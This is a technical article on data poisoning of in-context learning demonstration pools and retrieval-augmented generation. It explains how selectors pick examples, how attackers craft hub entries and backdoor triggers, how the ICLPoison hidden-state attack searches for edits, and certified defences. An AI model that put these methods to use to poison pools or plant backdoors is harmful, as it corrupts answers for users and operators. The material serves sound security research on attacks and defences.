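# Poisoning demonstration pools and retrieval-based example selection for in-context learning

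## In-context learning from a demonstration pool, and where an attacker can write

In-context learning gives a large language model a task by placing worked examples in its prompt. Each example, called a demonstration, pairs an input with its answer. The model follows the pattern to answer a new input, and its parameters do not change. Developers value the method because it needs no training and works with models they can reach only through a remote interface.

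Many systems store their demonstrations in a collection called the demonstration pool, and a procedure called a selector picks a few entries for each query. Anyone who can write to the pool can influence later answers without changing the model. Deliberately tampering with the pool is a form of data poisoning, and a poisoned entry is one that an attacker has added, altered or relabelled.

### From the pool to the answer

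*Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2024) shows a prompt with one demonstration, a film review that reads "contains no wit, only labored gags", followed by the word "Sentiment" and the answer "negative". The query comes next. It is a review that calls a film "powerful, accessible and funny", with the space after "Sentiment" left empty. The model assigns a probability to each word that could fill the space, and the system returns "positive" or "negative", whichever is more probable. If someone changes the demonstration's answer to "positive", the prompt now pairs a negative review with a positive label, and the model may or may not follow that example.

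In symbols, with a query x and demonstrations d₁ to d_k, each an input with its answer, the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} P(y \mid d_1, \dots, d_k, x)$$

The demonstrations, d, come from the pool. *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 22 papers and found that most used the task's own labelled training set as the pool. For the film-review task in Yu and colleagues' experiments, that set has 67,348 entries. Other pools mix several tasks or borrow examples from a related one. Some begin with unlabelled questions from users. A model generates several answers to each question, and the system keeps the most common answer if it passes a quality filter. This last kind of pool is the most exposed, because anyone who may ask a question can propose the input half of a future demonstration. The filter tests how consistent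 the model's answers are, which reveals little about the person asking.

The selector takes k entries from the pool, often a handful; Yu and colleagues use eight in their main experiments. The system then arranges them in a prompt. Luo and colleagues cite evidence that models are more likely to give answers that appear near the end of the prompt, so a poisoned entry's position can change how much it affects the output.

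### How selectors choose

The simplest selector draws entries at random, either once for the whole task or separately for each query. An entry's wording therefore doesn't affect its chance of selection.

Similarity-based retrieval ranks the pool by similarity to the query and takes the top k entries. BM25, a standard search-engine formula, scores an entry by the words it shares with the query, adjusting for how often they occur and how long the entry is, but it doesn't count synonyms as matches. Embedding retrieval can match synonyms such as "hilarious" and "funny" because it turns each text into a vector with a neural network such as Sentence-BERT and compares the vectors, usually by the cosine of the angle between them.

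*Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* (2026) describes this family of selectors as ranking pool entries by a score s(x_q, x_i) and taking the top k, where x_q is the query and x_i is the entry's input. The score does not include the entry's answer, so an attacker can swap the label on an existing entry without changing its rank.

Plain ranking also scores each entry separately, so near-duplicates can fill several places in one prompt. Luo and colleagues describe two remedies. A selector can group the pool into k clusters and take the best match from each, or it can choose entries one at a time, taking into account those already chosen. Either should make it harder for similar poisoned entries to fill the prompt, although their designers wanted variety rather than security. Other systems train the retriever. A scoring model measures how probable the right answer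 becomes when a given demonstration precedes the query, and the retriever learns to rank demonstrations higher when they raise that probability.

Nearest-neighbour label voting, or kNN-ICL, uses the pool differently. In the original version, by Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *kNN Prompting*, the system runs each stored example through the model in advance, behind a fixed set of demonstrations, and saves the model's whole probability distribution over the next word together with the example's label. A new query gets the same treatment. The system finds the stored distributions nearest to the query's, measuring distance by Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another), and their labels vote. Yu and colleagues instead mix the vote with the model's own output, giving the neighbours a weight of 0.2:

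$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \left[\, 0.8\, P(y \mid \text{prompt}) + 0.2\, v(y) \,\right]$$

Here v(y) is the share of neighbours with label y. With two labels, a unanimous vote against the model's preferred label changes the answer only if the model gives that label a probability below 0.625. In the original version, the vote alone determines the answer. In both versions, a stored entry can affect the answer without appearing in the prompt.

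Other selectors score examples by their estimated effect on accuracy. Nguyen and Wong (2023), in *In-context Example Selection with Influences*, build many prompts from random subsets of the pool and test each on a set of validation questions. An example's influence is the average accuracy of the prompts that contain it minus the average accuracy of those without it. The k examples with the highest influence are then used for every query. Their pools hold 400 examples, and each appears in at least 30 prompts on average. With ten examples per prompt, that takes 1,200 prompts, and running each over 200 validation questions takes 240,000 model calls.

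Vinay M.S., Van and Wu (2024), in *In-Context Learning Demonstration Selection via Influence Analysis*, reduce the computation by training a small classifier on embeddings of the examples and estimating how each example affects the classifier's validation loss. They also describe a version that includes similarity to the query in the score, so the selection varies by query. Such selectors should tend to drop a poisoned entry that lowers accuracy on the validation questions, but they protect much less against one that does harm only on queries absent from the validation set.

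### What an attacker can change

Adding entries requires the least access, at least where a pool grows from public sources or user traffic. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) study this case in *PoisonedRAG* for retrieval-augmented generation, where a system fetches passages of text rather than worked examples. Their attacker adds a few passages for each targeted question. If the database is built from Wikipedia, the attacker could do this by editing Wikipedia pages, and they cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. An insider could add passages to a company's private collection.

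Overwriting entries requires write access to existing records. One of Yu and colleagues' attacks replaces half of the original demonstrations with sentences from unrelated news text. A subtler attacker makes small changes only to an entry's text. In *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the attacker controls part of the pool and can swap synonyms, change single characters or add a few tokens to the end of an input, but always keeps the original label.

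An attacker who can add an entry to the pool may not control its label. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes ordinary poisoning, where the attacker sets the label, from clean-label poisoning, where someone else does. A customer who submits a review that staff will later label is limited to clean-label poisoning. A poisoned entry with a false answer is called dirty-label. The taxonomy covers training data, but the same distinction applies to demonstration pools.

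An attacker may also leave every entry unchanged and influence only which ones the selector picks. This can still do harm because genuine examples differ in value. Nguyen and Wong report a performance gap of up to 16.3% between prompts built from the most and the least helpful examples.

Many published attacks assume stronger access than any of this. In *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), the attacker controls the entire deployment process, including prompt construction, while users can only submit queries. Other attacks bypass the selector by editing demonstrations that are already in the prompt. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) do this in *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*. Yu and colleagues' label-swapping attack tries false labels on the chosen demonstrations and keeps those that make the correct answer less probable.

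### What an attacker knows

An attacker who can write to the pool may or may not know the queries that users will send, the retriever that ranks the pool, or the model that answers. The NIST taxonomy calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, black-box if the attacker has little or none, and gray-box for cases in between. An attacker who cannot inspect the real model can craft entries using a surrogate, a model they can inspect, and hope that the entries have the same effect on the real one.

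| Attack | Where the attacker writes | Query | Retriever | Answering model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Part of the pool | Unknown | None; random draw | Unknown; uses a surrogate |
| Zou and colleagues | New passages in the database | Known | Known in one setting, unknown in the other | Unknown |
| Wang and colleagues, basic version | The prompt | Known | Bypassed | Output probabilities visible |
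| Wang and colleagues, transferable version | The prompt | Unknown | Bypassed | Output probabilities visible |
| Yu and colleagues, label swaps | The prompt | Known | Bypassed | Output probabilities visible |

Papers use "black-box" for different levels of attacker access. Wang and colleagues use it for an attacker who can see how the model's probabilities change after every edit, while Zou and colleagues use it for one who can query neither the retriever nor the model. A success rate measured in the first setting is therefore weak evidence of how well an attack would work in the second.

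### What an attacker wants

The attacker's broadest goal is to lower accuracy on the whole task, which the NIST taxonomy calls availability poisoning. He et al. pursue this goal. According to the taxonomy, an attacker who simply flips labels in ordinary model training may need to poison a large percentage of the samples to achieve it, and the damage tends to show up in routine accuracy checks.

Targeted poisoning aims at one chosen query or a small set of them. Zou and colleagues' attacker picks a question and a false answer in advance and does not care about other questions, so overall accuracy can stay almost unchanged.

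A backdoor attack changes answers only when the query contains a trigger, which is a particular word or pattern. *ICLShield* (2025) formally defines the aim as making the model return the correct answer to an input without the trigger and the attacker's chosen answer to the same input with it. The attacker therefore needs to influence both the pool and the query, since a poisoned pool has no effect until a query contains the trigger. The attack can work without false labels. *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* describes a version that adds a trigger sentence to some negative film reviews and keeps their correct labels, so that the model associates the sentence with the negative label.

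### Three meanings of attack success rate

Most studies report an attack success rate (ASR), but they do not all define it the same way. Yu and colleagues divide the drop in accuracy under attack by the clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues use the share of originally correct predictions that become wrong. In backdoor studies, the natural measure is the share of triggered queries that return the attacker's answer. Zou and colleagues, who study targeted attacks, similarly use the share of target questions that return the chosen false answer.

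Suppose a model classifies 200 film reviews, 100 positive and 100 negative, and gets 80 of each right. An attacker then poisons the pool and puts a trigger in all 200 reviews to make the model answer "negative". Of the 80 positive reviews it had right, the model now labels 48 negative. Of the 20 negative reviews it had wrong, it now labels 16 negative, which is correct. The total number of correct answers falls from 160 to 128.

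| Definition of ASR | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relative loss of accuracy | (160 − 128) / 160 | 20% |
| Correct predictions flipped | 48 / 160 | 30% |
| Triggered positive reviews answered "negative" | (20 + 48) / 100 | 68% |

The relative loss is lowest because the 16 accidental corrections offset part of the damage. The last figure is highest partly because it includes 20 positive reviews that the model already labeled negative, so it would be 20% with no attack. Counting all 200 triggered reviews, including those whose correct answer is "negative", would raise it to 82%.

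The scales also differ at the top. An attack that reduces a two-label classifier from 90% accuracy to 50%, which is chance, has an ASR of 44% when ASR is defined as relative loss in accuracy. A score of 100% would require the model to be wrong every time. The first two definitions agree when an attack never corrects a wrong answer.

### Two conditions for success

Zou and colleagues derive two conditions that a malicious passage must meet. The retriever must return it for the target question, and the model must give the attacker's answer when the passage serves as context. They test the second condition with the passage as the only context, because they reason that a passage that works alone is more likely to work alongside others. The two conditions can conflict. For example, a passage identical to the question would rank at the top but might not lead the model to answer falsely.

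Both conditions also apply to demonstrations. A poisoned demonstration must be selected, and it must then change the model's answer. A passage can state the false answer outright, while a demonstration usually shows only how someone answered another input, so it influences the model less directly. But a demonstration keeps its answer in a separate field, so a retriever that reads only inputs will rank a close match to the query highly whatever its label. This removes some of the conflict between the two conditions that Zou and colleagues had to work around.

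For a single poisoned entry that can act only through the prompt, the chance of success on a query is a product:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{selected}) \times P(\text{answer changes} \mid \text{selected})$$

An entry that is selected for 1% of prompts and changes the answer in 90% of those succeeds on 0.9% of queries. Attacks that edit the prompt directly don't depend on selection, so their success rates probably overstate what the same edits would achieve from inside a pool. In kNN-ICL, an entry is selected if it is among the neighbours that vote. When an attacker only steers the choice among genuine examples, the entry that must be selected is a genuine one that happens to mislead. If examples are drawn at random, the attacker can raise the chance of selection only by controlling more of the pool. With similarity-based retrieval, the wording of a single entry can raise it too.

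## How a small share of the pool becomes a large share of the prompt

The amplification ratio measures how much selection helps an attacker. The poison rate is the fraction of entries in the whole pool that are poisoned, and the prompt share is the fraction of demonstrations in one prompt that are poisoned. The amplification ratio is the prompt share divided by the poison rate. Selection favours the poisoned entries when the ratio is above 1 and tends to leave them out when it is below 1.

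### Random draws

Suppose a pool holds N entries, n of them poisoned, and the selector draws k at random without repeats. Each place in the prompt goes to a poisoned entry with probability n/N. The expected prompt share therefore equals the poison rate, and the expected amplification ratio is 1. The chance that a prompt contains at least one poisoned entry is

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - \binom{N-n}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k} \approx 1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^{k}$$

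If each prompt uses eight demonstrations drawn at random from a pool of 10,000 entries that includes 10 poisoned ones, about 0.8% of prompts contain at least one poisoned entry, and only about one in 40,000 contains two or more. The attacker would need about 830 poisoned entries to get at least one into half of all prompts, and about 5,600 to fill at least five of the eight places in half of all prompts.

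If the system draws one set of demonstrations for the whole task, the 0.8% is the chance that every prompt contains a poisoned entry. The average exposure is the same, but the attack reaches either all users or none.

### Similarity-based retrieval

Under similarity-based retrieval, a poisoned entry p enters the prompt when fewer than k other entries score higher for the query. Leaving ties aside, the condition is

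$$\left|\{\, i \neq p : s(x_q, x_i) > s(x_q, x_p) \,\}\right| < k$$

The pool size N does not appear in it. A million entries on other subjects make no difference if they all score below p. A larger pool can make the attack harder by containing more genuine entries close to the query, but this matters little if the attacker can write an even closer entry.

If five poisoned entries in a pool of 10,000 lie closer to the query than any genuine entry, they fill five of the eight demonstration places in the prompt. The poison rate is 0.05% and the prompt share is 62.5%, so the amplification ratio is 1,250.

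Large ratios can mislead because they depend heavily on pool size. The same five entries would have a ratio of 125 in a pool of 1,000 and 125,000 in a pool of a million, even though the prompt would be identical. With k or fewer poisoned entries, the ratio can't exceed N/k, so 1,250 is the maximum for this pool. A very low poison rate may only mean that the pool is very large, so the number of poisoned entries is a better guide to the attacker's effort.

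Zou and colleagues report the prompt share, which they call precision. Their system retrieves five passages per question. Each trial targeted ten questions, with five malicious passages for each, so the poison rate has to count all 50. The figures below are for an attacker who could not inspect the retriever.

| Database | Texts | Poison rate | Prompt share | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
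| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 0.0019% | 96% | about 51,000 |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 0.0010% | 100% | about 105,000 |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 0.0006% | 89% | about 157,000 |

MS-MARCO has the lowest prompt share and the highest ratio, simply because it is the largest database.

Selecting by cluster lowers these numbers. If the five poisoned entries are near-duplicates and all fall into one of eight clusters, only one enters the prompt, so the prompt share drops to 12.5% and the ratio to 250. An influence-based selector that uses fixed examples puts a poisoned entry in every prompt or in none.

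### When retrieval keeps poison out

If the five poisoned entries were instead recipes in a pool of film reviews, none would be likely to rank among the eight entries nearest to a film review, so the prompt share and the amplification ratio would probably both be zero. A random draw would put at least one of the five into about 0.4% of prompts, so similarity-based retrieval is safer than random selection against an attacker who carelessly inserts off-topic entries.

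Let f be the share of queries for which the selector picks a given entry. Every query fills k places in the prompt, so the values of f across the pool's N entries add up to k and average k/N, as in a random draw. An entry's amplification ratio is f divided by k/N. This ratio always averages 1 across the pool, so retrieval can only move places from some entries to others.

An attacker who relabels existing entries at random therefore gains nothing on average from retrieval. Relabeling doesn't change how entries are ranked, so the expected share of poisoned examples in the prompt still equals the poison rate. To raise that share, the attacker must choose or write entries that are close to likely queries.

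Retrieval can distribute places very unevenly. *HypRAG* (2026) reports a test in which 6,980 queries each retrieved ten passages from a pool of 100,000. With one embedding model, 97.45% of the passages were never retrieved, and the other 2.55% filled all 69,800 places, for an average ratio of about 39. Some passages had to be missed because there were fewer places than passages, but random draws would have missed only about 50%. The paper attributes this extreme case to the way the model combined word vectors into one vector per passage. But *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (2021) found a similar pattern in video search, where several retrieval methods returned a few videos extremely often and others never.

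### One query or all of them

An attacker targeting one known query needs no more poisoned entries than the prompt has slots for demonstrations. Attacking every query is much harder because the poisoned entries must cover the whole range of queries. Coverage is the share of queries for which at least one poisoned entry reaches the prompt.

If each poisoned entry is retrieved for a share c of queries, n entries can cover at most a share n × c, and less if some queries retrieve more than one of them. In a pool of 10,000 entries with eight examples per prompt, the average entry appears in 0.08% of prompts. At that rate, an attacker needs at least 1,250 poisoned entries to put one in every prompt and 6,250 to put five in every prompt. These are 12.5% and 62.5% of the pool, the same as their shares of the prompt, so entries retrieved at the average rate give no amplification.

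An attacker may have enough poisoned examples to change the answer to any one query but too few to change the answers to two. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, illustrate this with a classifier in which every stored example within a fixed distance of the query gets a vote. With three poisoned examples, the attacker can change the answer to either of two queries, but not to both.

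Passage search provides the best measurements of how many more passages an attacker needs as the targeted queries broaden. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, added passages to a collection of 8.8 million and tested nine retrievers, assuming an attacker who can inspect the retriever. When they targeted a single known query, one passage was enough to rank first. This held for all 50 queries tested, on every retriever. They then targeted queries about a concept, such as Harry Potter, writing the passages from half of the queries and testing them on the other half. Ten passages reached the top ten for more than half of the unseen queries, on average, with six of the nine retrievers. For general queries on any subject, a single passage had no effect, and a hundred reached the top ten for only 5–20% of unseen queries on most retrievers.

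Even that weak result involves a lot of amplification. Poisoned passages fill at least one of the ten places for 5–20% of queries, so their average share of the prompt is at least 0.5–2%, compared with a poison rate of about 0.001%. The ratio is at least 440 to 1,760, yet 80–95% of queries return no poisoned passage. When an attack targets many queries, reports should therefore give coverage, the share of queries that return any poisoned passage, along with the ratio.

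Ben-Tov and Sharif relate the choice of passages to the set-cover problem. Each possible passage covers some set of queries, and the attacker wants a few passages that together cover as many queries as possible. The general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently, so they group sample queries by similarity and write one passage for each group. *UniC-RAG* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method but keeps the groups equal in size. Ordinary clustering can put more than 20 queries in one group and a single query in another, and it is hard to write one passage that is close to every query in a large group.

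Geng and colleagues inserted 100 passages into databases of millions and got at least one retrieved for over 90% of 500 to 2,000 varied queries. This rate isn't directly comparable to the much lower 5–20% above because the tasks differ. Their attacker usually knows the target queries, so each passage has to serve only five to 20 of them. Their default retriever was also Contriever, which Ben-Tov and Sharif found unusually vulnerable. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests, a single passage reached Contriever's top ten for every unseen query about a concept.

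Many demonstration pools serve one task. A pool of film reviews, for example, mostly receives film reviews as queries, so attacking all its queries may be closer to attacking one concept than to attacking general web search. Ben-Tov and Sharif offer some support for this, as passages written for their broad set of queries reached the top ten more often on collections about a single subject, such as science or finance. But they tested passages, and their result doesn't show how many demonstrations an attacker would need.

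### Hubs

An attacker can cover many queries with few entries by using hubs, which are entries close to an unusually large number of queries. Some hubs arise naturally in embedding spaces, and an attacker can make one by writing an entry whose embedding is near the centre of the query embeddings.

The reason is a short piece of algebra. Write e_q for the vector of a query, e_p for the vector of the poisoned entry, and Q for a sample of queries. If similarity is the dot product, the entry's average similarity to the sample is

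$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} e_q \cdot e_p = \bar{e} \cdot e_p$$

where ē is the average of the query vectors. The attacker can therefore replace the whole sample with a single target, and an entry whose vector points towards ē does well on average. The section "Writing entries that the retriever will return" covers how attackers find text with such a vector.

An entry with a high average similarity to the queries still enters a particular prompt only if it is closer to that query than enough of the genuine entries. Suppose every query lies within 30 degrees of the centre, so that a hub at the centre has a cosine similarity of at least 0.87 with each of them. If the eighth-closest genuine entry typically lies 40 degrees from a query, with a similarity of 0.77, the hub enters every prompt. If that entry lies 20 degrees away, with a similarity of 0.94, the hub is left out of the prompts for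 queries more than 20 degrees from the centre. Hubs should therefore work best where queries are bunched together and genuine entries are sparse. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that retrievers with more tightly bunched embeddings tended to be more vulnerable.

In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) slightly altered one image, using 100 random captions as sample queries, and added it to an image-search gallery of 5,000. It ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test captions, while the strongest natural hub ranked first for 102. When each query retrieves one image, the altered image has an amplification ratio of about 4,200 and the natural hub about 20.

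Text is harder to manipulate than images because an attacker can adjust pixels by tiny amounts, as Zhang and colleagues point out, but has to build a text from whole words. That may be part of why one passage achieved nothing against general queries in Ben-Tov and Sharif's test. BM25 has no embedding space, so an attacker has no centre to aim for. A hub in BM25 would have to share words with many queries, and BM25's adjustment for length makes long lists of words less effective.

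An operator can look for hubs by counting how often each entry is retrieved. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) says hubs are retrieved for 20–50% or more of queries, while normal documents are expected to be retrieved for 2–5%. That normal range can't apply to every pool. If each prompt holds eight demonstrations from a pool of 10,000, the average entry appears in 0.08% of prompts, so an entry that appears in 2% is already retrieved 25 times as often as the average. Counting would probably miss an entry written for one rare query, because it would seldom be retrieved.

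### What nearest-neighbour voting guarantees

When the nearest entries vote on the answer, as they do in kNN-ICL, one can prove limits on the effect of poisoning. Such a proof, called a certificate, shows that no attack within a stated budget can change a particular answer.

Jia and colleagues start from a clean pool. Among the K nearest neighbours, let the winning label have s_a votes and the runner-up s_b. One poisoned entry can at most take a vote from the winner and give one to the runner-up, so it narrows the gap by no more than two. If ties go against the winner, the answer is safe from n poisoned entries whenever

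$$n \leq \left\lceil \frac{s_a - s_b}{2} \right\rceil - 1$$

Three poisoned entries cannot overturn a unanimous vote among eight neighbours, but the five near-copies in the earlier example would win it five to three. Jia and colleagues used 5,000 neighbours in their main image experiments, which allows much wider margins than a vote among eight.

An operator usually has a pool that may already contain poison. Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, therefore ask whether the answer would have been the same without up to n unknown poisoned entries. Only the K + n nearest neighbours need checking, because after any n entries are removed, the K nearest that remain all come from that group. The answer is certified if the winning label still wins in the worst case, where all n removed entries carried that label.

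Suppose eight neighbours vote on a film review, six for "positive" and two for "negative". The ninth-nearest entry is positive, and the tenth and eleventh are negative.

| Entries counted | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| 8 nearest | 6 | 2 |
| 10 nearest | 7 | 3 |
| 10 nearest, minus 2 positive | 5 | 3 |
| 11 nearest | 7 | 4 |
| 11 nearest, minus 3 positive | 4 | 4 |

The check certifies the answer "positive" against two poisoned entries, whether the pool holds a thousand entries or a billion. With three, the worst case is a tie, so the check fails. A failed check shows only that three poisoned entries could have decided the vote, not that anyone has poisoned the pool.

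If the system tunes K on the pool itself, a poisoned entry can change the answer even when it is far from the query. In an example from Li and colleagues, such an entry does this by changing the best value of K from 3 to 5. Their quick test therefore repeats the check for every candidate K and requires the same answer to win each time.

kNN-ICL adds a complication of its own. A poisoned entry among its fixed demonstrations can shift every distance at once, and the argument that one entry controls one vote then no longer holds. In Yu and colleagues' version, the certificate would also cover only the vote and not the model's own output.

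For classifiers with only a few examples per class, *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) compares average distances instead of counting votes. It measures the distance from the query to every example in a class, drops the largest and smallest distances, and averages the rest. It then chooses the class with the smallest average. The guarantee requires that fewer than half of a class's examples are poisoned, which is hard to ensure if an attacker can keep adding entries and retrieval picks the entries closest to the query.

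### Why a prompt is not a vote

These certificates depend on a fixed counting rule in which each entry has at most one vote. A language model reads all its demonstrations together and need not count their labels. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) found that replacing the labels with random ones lowered performance only marginally. If every label in a prompt is inverted, a vote will always follow the inverted labels, but *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) tested such prompts and concluded that small models "cannot flip their labels".

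Despite this resistance, a single demonstration can count for much more than one vote. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters use invented labels such as "foo" and "bar". Some attention heads (the components that pass information between positions in the text) compare the query's class with each demonstration's class and copy the labels of those that match. The matching demonstrations share a roughly fixed amount of attention, so each gets less when another is added. Other heads make the model less likely to output whichever label came last. A demonstration's weight therefore depends on its position and on the rest of the prompt.

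Gao and Gao also replaced the sentence in one demonstration with one from the opposite class and kept the label, in effect mislabelling the demonstration. In a test with six demonstrations, this cut the odds of the right answer by a factor of about 18. In Llama-3.2-3B the same kind of change cut the odds by only about a fifth, so no fixed number of votes describes both results.

An attack can fail even with a prompt share of 100%. In one of Zou and colleagues' comparisons on Natural Questions, the malicious passages were just copies of the target question. They filled all five places, but the model gave the attacker's answer to only 3% of the questions.

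Voting can restore a guarantee of correct answers under attack. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) split the retrieved passages into separate groups, get an answer from each group, and combine the answers so that no single group has much influence. One malicious passage can then corrupt only one group. On the question-answering dataset RealtimeQA, their method answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary retrieval. Under attack, it guaranteed correct answers to 38% of questions, while ordinary retrieval guaranteed none.

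However, the guarantee limits only the number of malicious passages in the prompt, not the number an attacker must plant to get them there. Xiang and colleagues mainly study one malicious passage among ten, because they consider an attacker unlikely to control all the top results of a trusted search engine. *PRA-RAG* (2026), which combines answers over sampled subsets of the retrieved texts, poisons one of eight texts by default (20%, rounded down). A demonstration pool ranked by plain similarity has no comparable protection. Five well-placed entries can fill five of the eight places in the prompt, and Xiang and colleagues do not attempt a guarantee when malicious passages outnumber the useful genuine ones.

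## Poisoning a pool from which examples are drawn at random

When a system draws its demonstrations at random, an attacker with a fixed number of entries can increase the damage only by making each entry more harmful when it appears in a prompt. ICLPoison, the attack by He and colleagues that makes small edits and leaves labels unchanged, is designed for this setting. The attacker doesn't know the queries, the answering model, the prompt template, or the number of demonstrations.

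### Why the attack targets hidden states

Attacks on ordinary training data usually exploit the training loss, the error that training tries to reduce. In-context learning has no training step, so He and colleagues instead targeted the model's hidden states, the vectors that each layer computes for each token (a word or piece of a word). They used the vectors for the last token of the prompt. Earlier research had found that at certain intermediate layers, these vectors summarize what the demonstrations convey about the task well enough for a model to answer correctly from them.

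He and colleagues added random noise to these vectors while Llama2-7B classified film reviews, an experiment reported in the preprint but not in the published version. Noise in every layer hurt accuracy more than noise in the single most informative layer, so they designed the attack to disturb all layers at once. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) later found that models given conflicting demonstrations encode both the correct and the corrupted rule in intermediate layers and resolve the conflict only in late ones. This fits the attack's design, since later layers might recover from a disturbance confined to one intermediate layer.

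The attacker looks for the edit δ that solves

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\; \min_{1 \le l \le L}\; \left\| \frac{h_l(x)}{\|h_l(x)\|} - \frac{h_l(\delta(x))}{\|h_l(\delta(x))\|} \right\|$$

Here x is the original input, δ(x) is the edited input, Δ is the set of permitted edits, and h_l is the last token's vector at layer l of the L layers. Dividing each vector by its length puts all layers on one scale. The distance then depends only on the angle between the two vectors, and ranges from 0 when they point in the same direction to 2 when they point in opposite directions.

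The score is the change in the least disturbed layer. In a three-layer model, an edit that moves the layers by 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 scores 0.1, so an edit that moves each layer by 0.3 is chosen instead, with a score of 0.3.

To compute the score, the attacker builds a short prompt from one demonstration and a stand-in query from the same task. The prompt's last token is an arrow marking where the answer would go. The attacker edits each entry separately, without considering which other entries might share its prompt. The formula includes neither the correct answer nor a wrong answer preferred by the attacker, so movement in any direction raises the score.

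### The search for edits

The attacker may make five edits per example. Trying every combination would take far too long, so He and colleagues use a greedy search, which chooses one edit at a time and doesn't revise earlier choices.

For synonym replacement, the search deletes each word in turn and selects the five whose deletion moves the hidden states furthest. For each of these, it tries the closest words in GloVe, a published set of word vectors, and keeps the one that moves the hidden states furthest. Character replacement works the same way with single characters, drawing on letters, digits, punctuation and spaces. The third version adds a five-token suffix to the input. It starts with random tokens and replaces them one position at a time, trying the model's whole vocabulary at each.

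On the film reviews, making five edits to an example took an average of 197 seconds for characters, 343 for synonyms and 571 for suffixes. The pool has about 67,000 entries, so editing a tenth of it with synonyms would take about 27 days if the attacker processed the examples one at a time. An attacker can do this work in advance and spread it over many machines.

Editing an example may make its unchanged label wrong. Close neighbours in GloVe aren't always synonyms. In the published examples, for instance, "crude oil" becomes "coarse oil" and "concern" becomes "stress". The problem is worst on CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is acceptable English. Stray characters or a meaningless suffix can make an acceptable sentence unacceptable, so some of the CoLA poison probably has false labels and is dirty-label in effect.

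Five edits can also change much of a short text. The film reviews average 14.8 tokens, so five synonyms replace at least a third of the words in a typical review. News items in another of the datasets average 62.4 tokens, so five edits are much easier to overlook in them.

### Results with the whole pool poisoned

He and colleagues tested eight models on five classification datasets. Each prompt held five demonstrations drawn at random, and the reported accuracy is an average over five runs. In the main experiments they poisoned the entire pool, as would happen if someone downloaded a dataset that an attacker had prepared. For comparison, they also replaced every label with a random one. The figures below are for Llama2-7B, with edits crafted on the same model.

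| Dataset | Labels | Clean | Random labels | Synonyms | Characters | Suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 2 | 88.6% | 82.1% | 18.5% | 26.8% | 20.4% |
| CoLA (acceptable English) | 2 | 63.8% | 55.5% | 15.3% | 22.7% | 13.6% |
| Poem (sentiment of verse) | 3 | 62.9% | 51.4% | 18.1% | 23.3% | 17.2% |
| Emo (emotion in tweets) | 4 | 73.1% | 43.6% | 11.9% | 17.5% | 12.7% |
| AG (news topics) | 4 | 73.2% | 57.0% | 13.6% | 19.4% | 11.9% |

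Edited inputs with their original labels lowered performance far more than unedited inputs with random labels. Random labels lowered performance by only 6.5 points on SST2 but by almost 30 on Emo. Part of the reason may be that a random label is still correct half the time on SST2, which has two labels, but only a quarter of the time on Emo, which has four.

Accuracy on SST2 also fell with fewer edits, from 88.6% to 70.1% with one synonym per example, 52.9% with two, and 39.1% with three. It made little difference that the attacker did not know the prompt. With five synonyms, accuracy was 17.9% and 18.2% under two other templates, and 14.3% and 19.3% with three and seven demonstrations, respectively.

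The published version adds a test in which Sentence-BERT retrieves similar examples as demonstrations. Accuracy on SST2 was 91.6% with a clean pool and 17.4% with a pool poisoned by synonym edits. Every entry in the poisoned pool had been edited, so any selection method would have chosen only poisoned demonstrations. The test therefore shows that choosing similar examples doesn't make the edits harmless, but not whether retrieval would favour poisoned entries over clean ones.

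### Transfer to other models

An attacker can't read the hidden states of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so He and colleagues used Llama2-7B as a surrogate and gave the resulting examples to both models. They describe the loss as about 10 points. Averaged over the five datasets, GPT-4 lost 9 to 11 points and GPT-3.5 lost 11 to 14, depending on the type of edit. GPT-4's losses on individual datasets ranged from 4 points on Emo with synonyms to 16 on CoLA with suffixes. On average, GPT-4 lost the least with character edits, although He and colleagues call it particularly susceptible to them.

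The same examples worked better against five other open models. On SST2, synonym edits made for Llama2-7B left these models with 30% to 40% accuracy, compared with 15% to 20% for edits made for each model. He and colleagues conclude that smaller models are more susceptible. This is true of the open models as a group compared with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but not among the open models themselves. Pythia-2.8B, the smallest, lost 38 points, while MPT-7B, more than twice its size, lost 59.

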